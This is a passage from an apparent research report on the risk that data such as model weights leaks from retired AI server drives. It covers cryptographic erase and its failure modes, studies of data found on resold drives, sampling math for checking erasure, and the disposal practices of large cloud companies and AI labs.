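If the data key is gone, the buyer has to guess it, and a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. This protection depends on the random number generator that created the key. If a faulty generator could produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys, a computer testing a billion keys per second would try them all in 18 minutes.

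Destroying the wrapping key is enough only if nothing else can unwrap the data key. A drive with several passwords may store a separate wrapped copy of the data key for each one, and the erase command has to make every copy unusable. Destroying the data key itself is simpler, because any leftover passwords or wrapping keys, including those sealed in the server's TPM, then have nothing to unwrap.

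An AI company can cryptographically erase a self-encrypting drive before selling it, even if it never set a password to lock the drive. These drives encrypt everything from the start, and a password only controls who can use the data key.

### When cryptographic erase fails

Destroying an encryption key does not erase data that the drive stored before encryption began. If engineers use a server for a month before turning on software encryption for its boot drives, the operating system encrypts the current files, but unencrypted versions may remain in the spare flash. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erase when a drive stored data before it was encrypted, or when the owner does not know whether it did.

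Manufacturers sell many drives with encryption disabled because of import and export restrictions, according to *Data Sanitization for the Circular Economy* (Hands, Bangert and colleagues, 2022). The owner has to use block erase or overwriting on these drives, so it is worth checking the exact model before planning how to erase a fleet.

Cryptographic erasure also fails if a copy of the data key survives. Software encryption often stores keys in the file system, where backups can copy them. The Trusted Computing Group's *Key Per IO Security Subsystem Class SSC Specification FAQ* describes how some newer drives receive their keys from outside, so that each customer sharing a drive can use a different one. The company selling such a drive may have no way to confirm that every customer has deleted their keys.

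The drive itself may keep an old copy of the data key. If it manages the flash that holds the key like any other flash, writing a new key may leave the old one on another page, as with an ordinary file. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise owners to ask drive makers how they handle this, and what happens if the part of the chip that holds the key is defective. Their sample manufacturer's answer describes a hypothetical drive that tries to rewrite the defective location, then continues and reports success if everything else worked. That drive also keeps its device logs after the erasure.

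### What tests of real drives found

Wei and colleagues also tested the drives' built-in erase commands. Eight of their 12 drives reported support for the older command that was then standard. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers could not tell whether its erasure had worked. Of the other seven, four erased reliably. Two erased only if their firmware had recently been reset, but correctly reported when they failed. The last reported success but left all its data intact, and a computer could still open its file system.

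The study is now 15 years old, and none of its drives supported the block erase command that was then being added to the standards, so it is little guide to how often today's drives fail. It does show why a success message is weaker evidence than an inspection. The drive that wrongly reported success would pass a check of its status report alone, but anyone who tried to open a file on it would have noticed the problem.

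In 2018 Meijer and van Gastel disclosed flaws in how drives protect their encryption keys. Their paper, *Self-encrypting deception*, covers nine models from three manufacturers that together made about 60 percent of the SSDs sold between 2014 and 2018. On several models, the data key did not depend on the owner's password, so someone with enough skill could read a locked drive without the password. On others, this was true only in certain settings. The manufacturers confirmed the problems and released or began work on updates.

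Those experiments tested locking, not erasure. A drive with a useless lock can still be safe to sell if it destroys the data key. Meijer and van Gastel found no fault in how the drives generated their keys. The results matter most for owners who sell or return drives that are locked but not erased.

Samsung's 840 EVO moved its stored keys to a new place in flash about once in every 20 updates, leaving the old copy behind. About a week of office use normally overwrote that copy, but a drive that goes straight from a rack to a reseller gets no such use. The old key could in principle undo a cryptographic erase, though the researchers did not test this. Samsung told them it had fixed the problem in the next model.

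Nearly all these drives were consumer models, so they may not represent the drives in AI servers well. Seagate told CERT/CC, a center that coordinates reports of security flaws, that its self-encrypting drives had certified protections against these attacks. Hands and colleagues write that companies have verified that even forensic analysis cannot recover purged data, but they cite no results.

Huffman and Prewitt (2024) told a storage conference that the quality of drive encryption still varied between products and was tedious to audit. They presented L.O.C.K., an open design for the part of a drive that handles keys. In this design, the drive's main firmware never has access to the data key, according to the CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the project. Google and Microsoft have committed to using L.O.C.K. It was still approaching version 1.0 in October 2025, according to the Open Source Firmware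 Conference's *OCP L.O.C.K* (2025), so it does not help with the servers companies are retiring now.

Standards groups have also discussed independent testing. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2024) reported that the IEEE group was exploring a program to certify that drives sanitize correctly. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, January 2026) still listed what counts as proof of sanitization as an open question.

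### How long the encryption has to last

The buyer of a cryptographically erased drive may have an encrypted copy of everything that was on it. The encryption must therefore hold for as long as the data is worth stealing. That might be only a few years for model weights, which soon lose value as newer models appear, but decades for medical records.

Most self-encrypting drives use the AES cipher in XTS mode. Hands and colleagues note that the National Security Agency considers AES with 256-bit keys resistant to quantum computers. Chandramouli and colleagues warn that encrypting a lot of data under one key makes the key easier to find, and they now describe this risk as high because drives have grown so large. A 2025 revision of the XTS standard therefore recommends encrypting at most 1 TiB (about 1.1 TB) per key and sets a limit of 256 TiB. A 3.84 TB drive with a single key exceeds the recommendation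 but is far below the limit. This gives manufacturers a reason to change their designs, but it doesn't mean that anyone can decrypt existing drives.

Somebody may one day find a better way to attack the cipher, and a former owner cannot re-encrypt a drive it has already sold.

An owner who is still worried can run a block erase after the cryptographic erase. Once the encrypted data is gone too, a buyer can't decrypt it even if codebreaking improves. This has little downside for an SSD, since the drive remains reusable.

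### Drives that nobody erases

A drive that has failed may be unable to run an erase command. Hands and colleagues put the failure rate of SSDs at generally under 0.44 percent a year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 drives could have about 40 failures a year, or 200 over five years. SSDs fail mainly because of faulty firmware, often while the hardware still works, so the data may be intact and someone who repairs the fault might be able to read it.

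An owner should destroy failed drives instead of returning them under warranty. Turning on drive locking when a server is new also helps, because a drive that fails while locked stays locked if its encryption is sound.

Boot drives are easy to forget because they are separate from the large data drives. A technician who removes one of the B200's two mirrored boot drives and misses the other leaves a full copy of the logs, settings and passwords in the machine. The drives on BlueField network cards are even less obvious.

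Drives missing from the inventory are harder to find, because they leave no failed command to investigate. Technicians swap drives during repairs, and a spare may sit in a drawer for years without appearing on any list. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that erasure certificates prove that the owner erased particular drives, but not all of them. To find the missing ones, the owner has to record each drive's serial number when it arrives and compare that list with the erasure records before any equipment leaves.

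### What a random check can catch

Suppose that a cloud provider retires 100,000 drives and misses 0.1 percent of them. One hundred drives then leave with data on them. If a share m of the drives still has data and an inspector examines n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

P(finding one) = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If m is 0.1 percent, checking 300 drives gives only a 26 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. Reaching a 95 percent chance requires checking about 3,000. The table shows how quickly the number of drives to check grows as mistakes become rarer, adjusted for the inspector not picking the same drive twice.

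| Share of drives missed | Drives with data, out of 100,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | About 26,000 |

A clean sample of 3,000 drives is only modestly reassuring, because nearly 100 drives could still leave with data on them. If the inspector does find a drive with data, the owner has to look for others.

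Because mistakes tend to affect whole servers, an inspector can find them with fewer checks by testing one drive per server rather than every drive in each chosen server. If the 100 missed drives are in ten servers with ten drives each, checking one drive in each of about 2,600 servers gives a 95 percent chance of finding a mistake. Checking all ten drives in each chosen server would require examining about 26,000 drives for the same chance.

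A full comparison of serial numbers can find a drive that was never on the list of erased drives, which sampling from that list cannot do. Software can run the comparison for all 100,000 drives. Sampling is more useful for catching erase commands that reported success but failed, but reading a drive through its normal connection shows only data at addresses the server can reach. That check would have exposed the drive with the false success message in the 2011 study, but not old data left in spare flash.

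### Shredding or reuse

Destruction is attractive to an AI company because it works on dead drives, does not depend on firmware and leaves no encrypted data that someone might later decrypt. A manager can also watch a drive being shredded, which is more convincing than a log entry. Chandramouli and colleagues call destruction the most certain method, though expensive and wasteful.

But shredding is a poor way to destroy a drive. Hands and colleagues report that it is no longer an approved method under IEEE 2883, because a 2 mm square of a hard disk's platter can hold large amounts of recoverable data. At one terabit per square inch, roughly the typical density of modern disks, that fragment would hold about 775 MB. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against shredding for all but the least sensitive data, and list melting, burning and disintegration among the alternatives.

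The drives in AI servers store data on chips rather than platters, and a shredder set for hard disks might leave some chips whole. A thief could then read those chips individually, though each would hold only part of a drive's contents, and if the drive encrypted its data, the thief would also need the key. An owner who pays for shredding should still ask how small the pieces will be.

Shredding also doesn't solve the inventory problem, because a drive missing from the list is as likely to be left unshredded as unerased. If the shredder is at another site, someone could steal intact drives on the way. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest running a cryptographic erase before sending a drive there.

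Hands and colleagues argue for reusing drives because purging them brings the risk of a data leak close to zero. They interviewed large cloud companies and ITAD firms, and estimated that owners destroy about 90 percent of hard disks after their first use. They cite research that found reusing a hard disk saved 5.5 kg of carbon dioxide emissions, while recycling its materials saved 0.02 kg. For SSDs, most manufacturing emissions come from the flash, so reuse should save more as capacities grow.

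Some of those contributors work for companies that earn money from used equipment, such as Iron Mountain and Sims, while others work for Seagate and Western Digital, which sell new drives. Hibbard's *Storage Sanitization* (2022) similarly recommends that owners avoid destruction if another method is adequate and seriously consider cryptographic erase. His employer, Samsung, also sells new drives, so it has no obvious interest in promoting used ones.

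Selling a drive is harder to justify if it held a valuable model. Suppose a server's eight data drives would fetch $4,000 and losing the model would cost its owner $1 billion. Selling the drives makes financial sense only if doing so adds less than 1 in 250,000 to the chance of losing the model. A well-run purge may meet that standard, but there is too little public test data to confirm it. For an ordinary dataset whose loss would cost $1 million, the threshold is 1 in 250.

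An AI company could reasonably purge most of its drives for resale and destroy those from the servers that ran its best models. It could instead purge the drives from those servers and reuse them itself, which avoids waste without handing them to a stranger. Either policy depends on the same inventory that erasure does, because the company must know which drives came from which servers.

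## What has been found on resold drives and servers

Researchers have been buying used drives and searching them for data since the early 2000s, and they have usually found some on between a third and four fifths of the drives. Most of the drives came from online marketplaces, where many sellers are private individuals, so the results are a poor guide to companies that retire thousands of AI servers. A few cases involving business equipment are more relevant, and in several of them the owner had paid another company to erase or destroy the equipment.

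### Drives from online marketplaces

Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, two MIT graduate students, carried out the first large study of data left on used drives. They bought 158 drives from eBay and other sources for less than $1,000, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*. Previous owners had properly erased only 12 of the 129 that worked. CBS News reported that 69 had recoverable files and 49 had significant personal data.

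Companies that sell data erasure or recovery ran many of the later studies. Blancco, which makes erasure software, worked with the recovery firm Kroll Ontrack on a 2015 study of used drives and phones, which Recycling Today covered in *Blancco Kroll Ontrack study finds data on resold devices*. Blancco's *A Chat With Paul Henry* describes a purchase of 200 drives in early 2016, and SC Media reported the results. Blancco staff in four countries bought another 159 drives in 2018, according to Paben's *Study finds sensitive data remains on used drives* (2019). Recycling Today's *Blancco Ontrack study examines hard drive data* gives the counts.

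Three other studies differ in the seller or type of drive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Second-Hand Storage Devices Offer a Trove of Personal and Business Info* describes a study of drives that Kroll Ontrack bought from private eBay sellers. TechRadar's *Millions of deleted files recovered in hard drives purchased online* describes a data recovery firm's tests of hard disks. TechRadar's *Here's why you should never sell used USB drives or SSDs* describes a study led by a student at Abertay University.

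| Study | Devices | Bought from | Share with recoverable data | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Shelat, 2003 | 129 working hard disks | eBay and other sellers | 53% | MIT students |
| Blancco and Kroll Ontrack, 2015 | 122 hard disks, SSDs and phones | Amazon, eBay, Gazelle | 48% of the drives | Erasure and recovery firms |
| Blancco, 2016 | 200 hard disks and SSDs | eBay, Craigslist | 78% | Erasure firm |
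| Kroll Ontrack | 64 drives | Private eBay sellers | 47% | Recovery firm |
| Blancco and Ontrack, 2019 | 159 hard disks and SSDs | eBay | 42% | Erasure and recovery firms |
| Abertay University | 100 USB drives and SSDs | Online | 68% | University student |
| Secure Data Recovery, 2023 | 100 hard disks | Online | 35% | Recovery firm |

Most of these sponsors profit when people worry about old drives, but the MIT students had nothing to sell, and their result falls in the middle of the range. How the researchers counted probably matters more than who sponsored them. In the 2019 study, 42 percent of the drives had some data, but only 16 percent had personal information. In the 2023 study, 30 of the 100 disks were damaged and one was encrypted. The firm recovered data from half of the remaining 69 or so.

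It is not clear whether sellers have become more careful. Comparitech, a consumer technology site, reported easily recoverable data on 54 percent of US disks and 63 percent of British disks bought in 2018, and a rising trend since a similar study in 2007. TechRadar's *Patients' details sold on old hard drives* describes an earlier series of studies by Glamorgan University, BT and a recycling firm, which found company or personal data on 62 percent of disks from eBay, after a slight improvement over three years.

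None of the mixed studies seems to give a separate figure for SSDs, which would matter most for AI servers. A buyer who can't read the chips directly should recover fewer deleted files from an SSD than from a hard disk. *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention* (2011) reports tests of 15 SSDs and one hard disk. When the operating system sent the SSD a list of addresses no longer in use, the researchers could recover nothing in most cases. This doesn't protect files the previous owner never deleted.

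### Equipment from companies

Garfinkel later traced some of his drives to their former owners to find out what had gone wrong. *Remembrance of Data Passed* (Garfinkel, 2004) describes a biotech start-up that shut down and got rid of its computers without considering the data on them. An electronics manufacturer had a policy of clearing its drives, but apparently used a format command that left the data in place. A disk from a Chicago bank's cash machine held more than 3,000 card numbers. The bank had hired a contractor to upgrade its machines, and the contractor had hired a subcontractor. Both the bank and the contractor assumed that somebody would erase the disk, but their contract didn't specify how.

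Craig Valli and Andrew Woodward of Edith Cowan University ran two Australian studies of drives from larger organizations. In 2007 they found significant sensitive data on 23 of 84 hard disks from large corporations, according to *Is Your Data Gone?* (2015). The following year they examined 48 lots bought at auction, mostly server disks. *The 2008 Australian study of remnant data* (Valli and Woodward, 2012) gives no overall rate for that year but notes that erasure was slightly more competent than before.

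Several of the 2008 lots were complete RAID arrays. One held 1.8 TB from a chemical supplier, including its whole catalogue and ordering system, with files less than three weeks old. So sellers sometimes keep together all the drives a buyer would need to recover a model. Another lot was a server advertised as unable to boot. Valli and Woodward got it running with other disks and found administrator passwords on the original ones. Many sellers also advertised that their disks came from banks, insurers or mining companies, which would help a thief target a particular kind of victim.

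Morgan Stanley's closure of two data centers in 2016 is the best documented case of a large company losing control of unerased drives. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), the bank hired a moving company with no experience of data destruction. The movers were supposed to work with a specialist firm that would erase the equipment, but they soon dropped the specialist and sold the equipment to another firm, which understood that the drives had already been erased. Many of the roughly 4,900 devices involved held no data, but they included 53 RAID arrays with about 1,000 hard disks.

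Nobody carried out the erasure step, and Morgan Stanley missed the signs. Entries stopped appearing in the specialist's database, which the bank could access but wasn't checking. The movers also sent Morgan Stanley papers from the new firm and called them certificates of destruction. The bank didn't review these papers, which confirmed only that the firm had taken possession of the devices.

In October 2017 an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley that he had bought some of the disks in an online auction and could read the bank's data on them. The bank recovered another 14 disks in 2021, and 13 of them together held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the disks were still missing when the SEC issued its order. Morgan Stanley's rules advised against moving several disks from one array together without secure transport, but the movers left them in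 their cabinets, and the next firm sold them still in the cabinets.

The bank didn't turn on encryption for the servers in its local branches until 2018, and because of a flaw it then protected only new or overwritten data. The bank later couldn't find 42 of these servers. It agreed to pay $35 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022). A banking regulator had already fined it $60 million over the data centers, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

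Used network equipment can reveal just as much. *How I (could’ve) stolen your corporate secrets for $100* (Camp, 2023) describes what ESET, a security software company, found on 18 used business routers it bought, of a kind that sells for $50 to $150. One was dead and two were a mirrored pair, which left 16 separate networks. For nine of these, the researchers could read the complete settings with ordinary commands. All nine sets identified the former owner, and eight contained keys that routers use to recognize each other. The sample is small, so even if ESET had chosen the routers at random, the share of similar routers with readable settings could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

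Erasure failed again, though different people were responsible for wiping the routers. Some former owners had paid a disposal firm to wipe or shred their routers, while others relied on outside companies to run their networks. One said its router had been stolen. Wiping a router often takes only a command or two. WeLiveSecurity's *Discarded not destroyed old routers reveal corporate secrets* (2023) cites an average price of about $2,800 for access to a company's network, so a criminal could profit from a single router.

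Disposal firms have also failed to erase drives before resale. MacSurfer's *You can still buy hard drives full of other people's data* describes a drive that still held customers' credit card details, even though the company that owned it had hired a service provider to erase and resell its old drives.

### Used parts sold as new

In 2025 almost 200 readers of Heise, a German technology site, reported that Seagate hard disks they had bought as new were used. The disks had run for an average of about 25,000 hours, or nearly three years. Heise's *Hard disk fraud* explains that someone had reset the usual record of operating hours but not a second log on the disks. Some of the disks came from official Seagate dealers.

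Seagate and Malaysian officials raided a workshop outside Kuala Lumpur that May and found almost 700 Seagate disks, according to Heise's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives*. Tom's Hardware's *Seagate spins up a raid on a counterfeit hard drive workshop* reports that they also found drives from Kioxia and Western Digital.

These disks are evidence that used drives are sold with false histories, but they don't show that data leaked. Seagate suspects they came from people in China who used them to earn the cryptocurrency Chia, and Chia Network's *Targeting a circular economy for storage* points out that its network stores no user data. But if used disks can reach official dealers as new, an AI company that loses track of a drive may find it hard to trace, and the buyer may not realize it had a previous owner.

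Memory chips from scrapped devices can also be resold. *In Search of Lost Data* (Schneider, Lautner and colleagues, 2025) examined 614 cheap USB drives sold as new, most of them bought through the trading site Alibaba. The researchers recovered earlier users' data from 75 of them, or 12 percent. They chose the cheapest products because they expected those to contain recycled chips, so the rate doesn't apply to new USB drives in general. They couldn't reliably predict from a drive's appearance, price or maker whether it held old data.

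Chips from scrapped SSDs can be reused, which is a reason to erase the drives before scrapping them. The most recent study of second-hand storage, *An Empirical Analysis of Security and Privacy Issues* (2025), evaluates formatting on devices such as USB drives, so it adds little about servers.

### The lack of cases from AI hardware

No one seems to have publicly reported finding model weights, training data or customers' conversations on a resold AI server or on drives from a GPU cluster. This is only weak evidence that such leaks are rare, because none of the studies above set out to buy AI hardware.

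For ordinary computers, Garfinkel suggested three possible reasons why people rarely reported finding data on used machines: most owners erased them properly, leaks were too common to be news, or few buyers noticed the data. His own results ruled out the first. News stories were rare at the time even though half of the used drives held recoverable files.

Cost is probably one reason nobody has repeated the study on AI servers. At early 2026 prices, 129 used servers with eight H100s each would cost between $19 million and $23 million. Buying only the drives would be far cheaper, but a researcher would struggle to tell which ones came from AI servers. A smaller study would leave a lot of uncertainty. If someone bought 20 servers from 20 different owners and found no leftover data on any of them, the true share of servers with leftover data could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent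 confidence level.

People who find data may have reasons to keep quiet. A spy or a thief would not announce it, and an honest buyer might just wipe the drive and use it. Researchers often protect the former owner, as ESET did by not naming any of the companies. Three of the companies never answered ESET, which tried for months to reach them. Morgan Stanley bought back the Oklahoma consultant's disks and didn't notify customers until July 2020, almost three years after his email. An AI company that lost only its own model might have no customers to notify, so a leak could stay secret for longer.

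The lack of public reports is evidence that buyers are not regularly finding complete copies of well-known closed models, since one of them would probably have posted a copy online by now. It is much weaker evidence that buyers are not finding passwords or fine-tuning data, or that no buyer has kept a model for private use.

### How far the results apply to AI servers

The drive studies measure the share of drives on sale that still contain data, which can be very different from the share of an owner's retired drives that leak. Suppose a company shreds 90 of every 100 retired drives and sells the other ten, four of which still contain data. A researcher who bought those ten would report a rate of 40 percent, but only 4 percent of the company's retired drives would have leaked. The AI companies with the most valuable models have the strongest reason to destroy their drives, so the drives that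 reach the market may come mainly from owners with less to lose.

Erasure also depends heavily on the seller. Garfinkel found 11 completely overwritten disks among the 176 he could copy, and eight came from a single eBay seller. Of the 22 that had been cleanly formatted, 18 came from one shop. Someone who bought 1,000 drives from one cloud provider would therefore learn a lot about that provider but very little about the rest of the market.

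Large AI operators have some advantages over the sellers in these studies. Many of their drives encrypt everything by default, while the 2023 study found only one encrypted disk in 100. A large operator can also run the same erasure process on every drive and check the results against an inventory, which should result in fewer mistakes than leaving erasure to thousands of private sellers. Valli and Woodward found that disks that seemed to come from small individual sellers were more likely to be unformatted, or formatted but not erased.

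But when a central process fails, as it did at Morgan Stanley, it can expose data from a whole data center at once. AI companies also replace equipment quickly, so staff have more machines to process and less time for each. When a company goes bankrupt, like the start-up in Garfinkel's study, the people who knew what was on its machines may have left before anyone sells them.

Valuable data can lower the risk of a leak by giving owners a reason to spend more on erasure, or raise it by giving buyers a reason to search harder, perhaps by repairing a failed drive or reading its chips directly. The academic studies mostly used tools available to any buyer, so they may understate what a well-funded buyer could recover.

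A single percentage for retired AI servers with readable drives would be misleading, because the rate could be near 100 percent for a bankrupt start-up and close to zero for a careful cloud provider. IT asset disposition (ITAD) firms are in the best position to measure it, since they could count how many GPU servers arrive with readable drives and group them by type of owner. None appears to have published such a count.

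## How clouds, AI labs and GPU rental firms dispose of hardware

The large cloud companies publish rules for erasing their drives, and Google and Microsoft also report how many parts they reuse or sell. AI labs and GPU rental firms publish far less. Many labs rent their machines, and many rental firms lease theirs or have borrowed against them, so the company whose data is on a drive often doesn't decide when or how to dispose of it.

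### Five large operators

The table compares what AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle have said publicly about disposal. "Not stated" means the company seems to have given no public answer, though it may well have an internal rule.

| Company | Can a drive that held data leave? | How does the company erase it? | Who checks? | Does it resell servers or accelerators? |
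|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Only after secure decommissioning | Techniques from NIST SP 800-88 | Outside auditors may test disposal | Not stated |
| Google | Yes, Google resells wiped drives | Overwriting, with a move to cryptographic erasure since November 2025 | Google, with "independent" checks on keys | Sells parts; accelerators not stated |
| Microsoft | Failed drives can go back to the manufacturer after erasure | Clearing, purging or destruction | Two employees supervise transport | Sells parts and may sell whole machines; GPUs not stated |
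| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Finds buyers for parts; types not stated |
| Oracle | Not stated | Under an internal policy | Not stated | Not stated |

AWS promises in its *Data Layer* that storage devices that held customer data will stay under its control until it has securely decommissioned them using techniques from SP 800-88. Those techniques include destruction, but also purging, which leaves a drive fit for sale. AWS also mentions standards for how to "eventually destroy" the devices, which suggests that it doesn't sell them, but it doesn't say that it destroys every one. It's less clear whether the promise also covers a firmware chip or a network card that held only AWS's own passwords.

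Outside auditors check AWS against more than 2,600 requirements during the year and may interview employees about how they dispose of media. AWS's *Data Center Controls* adds that auditors may test media disposal, depending on the compliance program. Customers have to read the relevant audit report to find out whether auditors did so. AWS doesn't mention resale on either page. Its chief executive has said that AWS had never retired an A100 except when it failed, so at that point the question of resale had hardly arisen for those chips.

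Microsoft gives more detail, but its statements aren't fully consistent. Microsoft's *Datacenter asset management* describes clearing, purging or destroying media before disposal. Elsewhere, Microsoft says it purges or destroys decommissioned devices, with no mention of clearing. The inconsistency may just be loose wording, but the difference matters for SSDs because clearing can miss data in the spare flash.

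Microsoft erases or destroys failed drives before returning them to the manufacturer for repair or replacement, so a failed drive can leave the company intact. Microsoft says that it overwrites the data completely. Presumably it destroys drives that no longer accept commands.

Microsoft sends retired equipment to six sorting sites it calls Circular Centers. In *Circularity in Action* (2025), Microsoft says that it cannot reuse parts from data-bearing devices and shreds them at the sorting sites or at the data centers. Any storage that leaves the secure area travels in sealed containers, and two employees supervise it until it is destroyed, which reduces the risk of theft. Microsoft also reports that one project recovered 90 percent of the rare earths and other materials from shredded hard disks. This reduces waste, but replacement drives still have to be manufactured.

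Microsoft sells other parts through an online auction, where approved ITAD firms bid for each lot and the highest bidder gets it, according to its *Four pillars of a successful circular datacenter hardware program* (2025). Some manufacturers' contracts forbid the resale of certain parts, sometimes until warranty support ends. When a valuable part takes too long to remove, Microsoft suggests selling the whole machine. This saves labor, but the management controller, the TPM and possibly a network card with its own drive must then be cleared too. Microsoft says its routing software gives staff disposal instructions that meet its security requirements, but it does not list them part by part. It shows GPU cards as server components but does not say where retired ones go.

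Buyers have to tell Microsoft how they disposed of each batch. They do this for its recycling statistics, so it is not a check on erasure. The headline statistic, a reuse and recycling rate of 90.9 percent in 2024, also says little about drives. Microsoft calculates it by weight:

rate = (weight reused + weight recycled × recycling efficiency) ÷ total weight

Microsoft's combined reuse and recycling rate would be 91 percent if it reused 10 kg out of 100 kg and recycled the other 90 kg at 90 percent efficiency, or if it reused 80 kg and recycled 20 kg at 55 percent efficiency. A shredded drive counts as recycled, and most of a server's weight is metal.

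Meta's *Design for Sustainability* (2025) describes reusing memory modules from old racks in new ones. Ordinary modules lose their data without power, so this is among the safest kinds of reuse. Meta's *2025 Sustainability Report* (2025) says the company also works with partners to recycle or sell other parts, but doesn't say which parts it sells or how it erases drives. Meta uses most of its servers for its own services, so fewer outside customers ask it for promises about data erasure.

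Oracle's Media Sanitization and Disposal Policy is meant to remove information from hard drives and other storage so that nobody can reconstruct it, according to Oracle's *Data protection*. An older version of that document, *Data Security*, lists the policy under decommissioning servers. Oracle runs data centers for OpenAI, so it would be useful to know what the policy requires for servers that held a commercial model.

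### What Google resells

Google is the only one of the five that openly reports reselling used drives in large numbers. In 2024 it recovered about 8.8 million components from retired data center hardware for reuse or resale. More than 3 million of these were hard drives that it had wiped, according to Gassmann and Ellis in *What we've learned in 10 years of data center circularity*. They do not say how many of the drives Google sold and how many it reused in its own data centers.

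If Google had sold all 3 million drives and failed to wipe even one in 100,000, 30 would have left with data on them. But these were hard drives, unless Gassmann and Ellis use the term loosely, and the local drives in AI servers are SSDs. The figure is therefore good evidence that Google considers a wiped drive safe to sell, but we can infer little from it about what happens to drives from AI servers.

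Google has sold more than 54 million components since 2015, including 2.6 million in 2025, according to the company's environmental report, as cited in *What Google's latest report means for ITAD* (Daoud, 2026). Sales in 2025 were about half the average of roughly 5 million a year. Drives and memory had become expensive, which may have led Google to keep more of them. Google reused another 7.5 million components internally in 2025, according to its *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*. The 2024 total combined reuse and resale, so the two years are hard to compare.

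Google dismantles retired servers and sends the parts for reuse, resale or recycling. Google's *Driving circularity through waste minimization efforts* calls this process the company's reverse supply chain. Dismantling the servers separates each drive from the TPM that could unlock it, but Daoud points out that Google does not report how anyone tracks the parts after they leave its custody.

The evidence above does not show what happens to retired accelerators. *Harvesting hardware* (Arshi and Smith, 2025) mentions accelerator machines as part of Google's fleet, but the components it lists as harvested in 2024 are circuit boards, processors, motherboards and hard disks. Google designs its own accelerators, TPUs, which would be hard for most buyers to use without the systems built around them, so it may simply scrap them. There seems to be no public figure for accelerators resold by any of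 the five companies, which is surprising if Philpot is right that large clouds dominate the supply of used GPUs.

### Google's move from overwriting to encryption

For almost two decades Google erased drives by overwriting them. Google (2024) describes how authorized staff wrote zeros over the whole drive and then verified in several steps that no data remained. If they could not erase a drive, they locked it away until it could be crushed or shredded. Google's earlier *Circular economy* also describes wiping parts and checking them several times before resale.

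In November 2025 Google began moving to cryptographic erasure. *The future of media sanitization at Google* (Pescitelli, 2025) attributes the change to drives becoming too large and complicated for overwriting to remain practical, and to the significant number of drives Google had to destroy each year because they failed verification.

Destroying an encryption key takes less than a second, while overwriting a 20 TB hard disk at 250 MB per second takes about 22 hours. Reading it all back takes about as long again. To process 3 million such disks in a year by overwriting, Google would need to keep about 15,000 of them running around the clock.

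The safety of the new method depends on where the keys are. Pescitelli says that Google protects all user data with several layers of encryption by default. According to Google's public description, its storage system splits data into chunks, encrypts each with a separate key, and then encrypts those keys with others that stay in a central key service. The drive can add its own layer underneath. Someone who bought a drive with its own key intact would get through that bottom layer, but to read the data they would also need keys from Google's central service, which were never on the drive.

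If a drive's own key wrongly survived on one drive in 10,000, and an outsider had the same chance of obtaining the right central keys, both failures would occur for one drive in 100 million, assuming they were independent. Holding keys centrally also helps with broken drives, because Google can delete a central key even when the drive no longer responds.

Layers of encryption make erasure harder to check. An inspector can read an overwritten drive and see zeros, but encrypted data looks random whether or not the key still exists, so reading the drive would not show that the erasure had been missed. An inspector could write a known pattern to the drive before the erasure and confirm afterwards that it had become unreadable, but that tests only the drive's own key. For the other layers, someone has to check the system that manages the keys.

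According to Pescitelli, independent mechanisms verify that Google has permanently deleted the keys for each drive. He says Google also gives extra protection to the secrets used in the process, such as the storage devices' keys, and rotates (replaces) keys so that one leaked key exposes less. He does not say whether "independent" means an outside company or a separate system within Google, and he gives no failure rates.

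Unlike overwriting, Google's new method leaves encrypted data on the drive that a buyer might later decrypt. A fault in a central key system could also affect many drives at once, whereas a failed overwrite normally affects one. I still expect the change to reduce the risk overall, mainly because erasure no longer depends on each drive finishing a day-long job. Pescitelli writes only about user data, but it seems reasonable to assume that Google treats its own model weights at least as carefully.

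Google Cloud customers depend on this process even for files they have already deleted. Google says it generally takes about two months to remove deleted data from active systems and up to six months to remove it from backups, so a drive that Google retires in the meantime may still have the data on it.

### Who owns an AI lab's machines

Google and Meta train models mostly on their own hardware, so the company that made the model also decides what happens to the drives. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of theirs. OpenAI uses Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others, and in November 2025 it announced a $38 billion agreement with AWS. Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon and Google, and in October 2025 it announced a deal for up to one million TPUs. In a normal cloud contract the provider keeps the hardware, so the lab cannot shred the drives itself.

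Outside investors may also own the hardware a lab uses. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that a separate company would raise about $20 billion, buy NVIDIA processors and rent them for five years to xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In an arrangement like that, the lab may run the machines while investors decide whether to sell them when the lease ends. Labs are also starting to build their own data centers. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers with the company Fluidstack. If Anthropic owns the servers there, it will need its own disposal process.

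The labs' security pages mostly cover topics other than hardware disposal, such as encryption, access controls and how long the labs keep customers' conversations. A promise to delete a conversation after 30 days applies to a record in a database and doesn't cover what happens to the drive that held the database.

Certificates cover disposal more directly. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise SOC 2 audits and certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard. One SOC 2 criterion, CC6.5, is that a company keeps protecting a physical device until nobody can recover the data on it. Control 7.14 of ISO 27001 requires a company to verify that sensitive data is gone from equipment with storage before disposing of it or reusing it.

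An audit of a lab may not cover the servers that ran its models. Under SOC 2's carve-out method, a company can leave its suppliers' controls out of its own report and rely on the suppliers' audits. A lab that rents from AWS can therefore pass its audit without its auditor seeing a retired drive. The AWS auditor may have seen some, but only to check the general process, not one customer's drives. Detailed SOC 2 reports are normally confidential.

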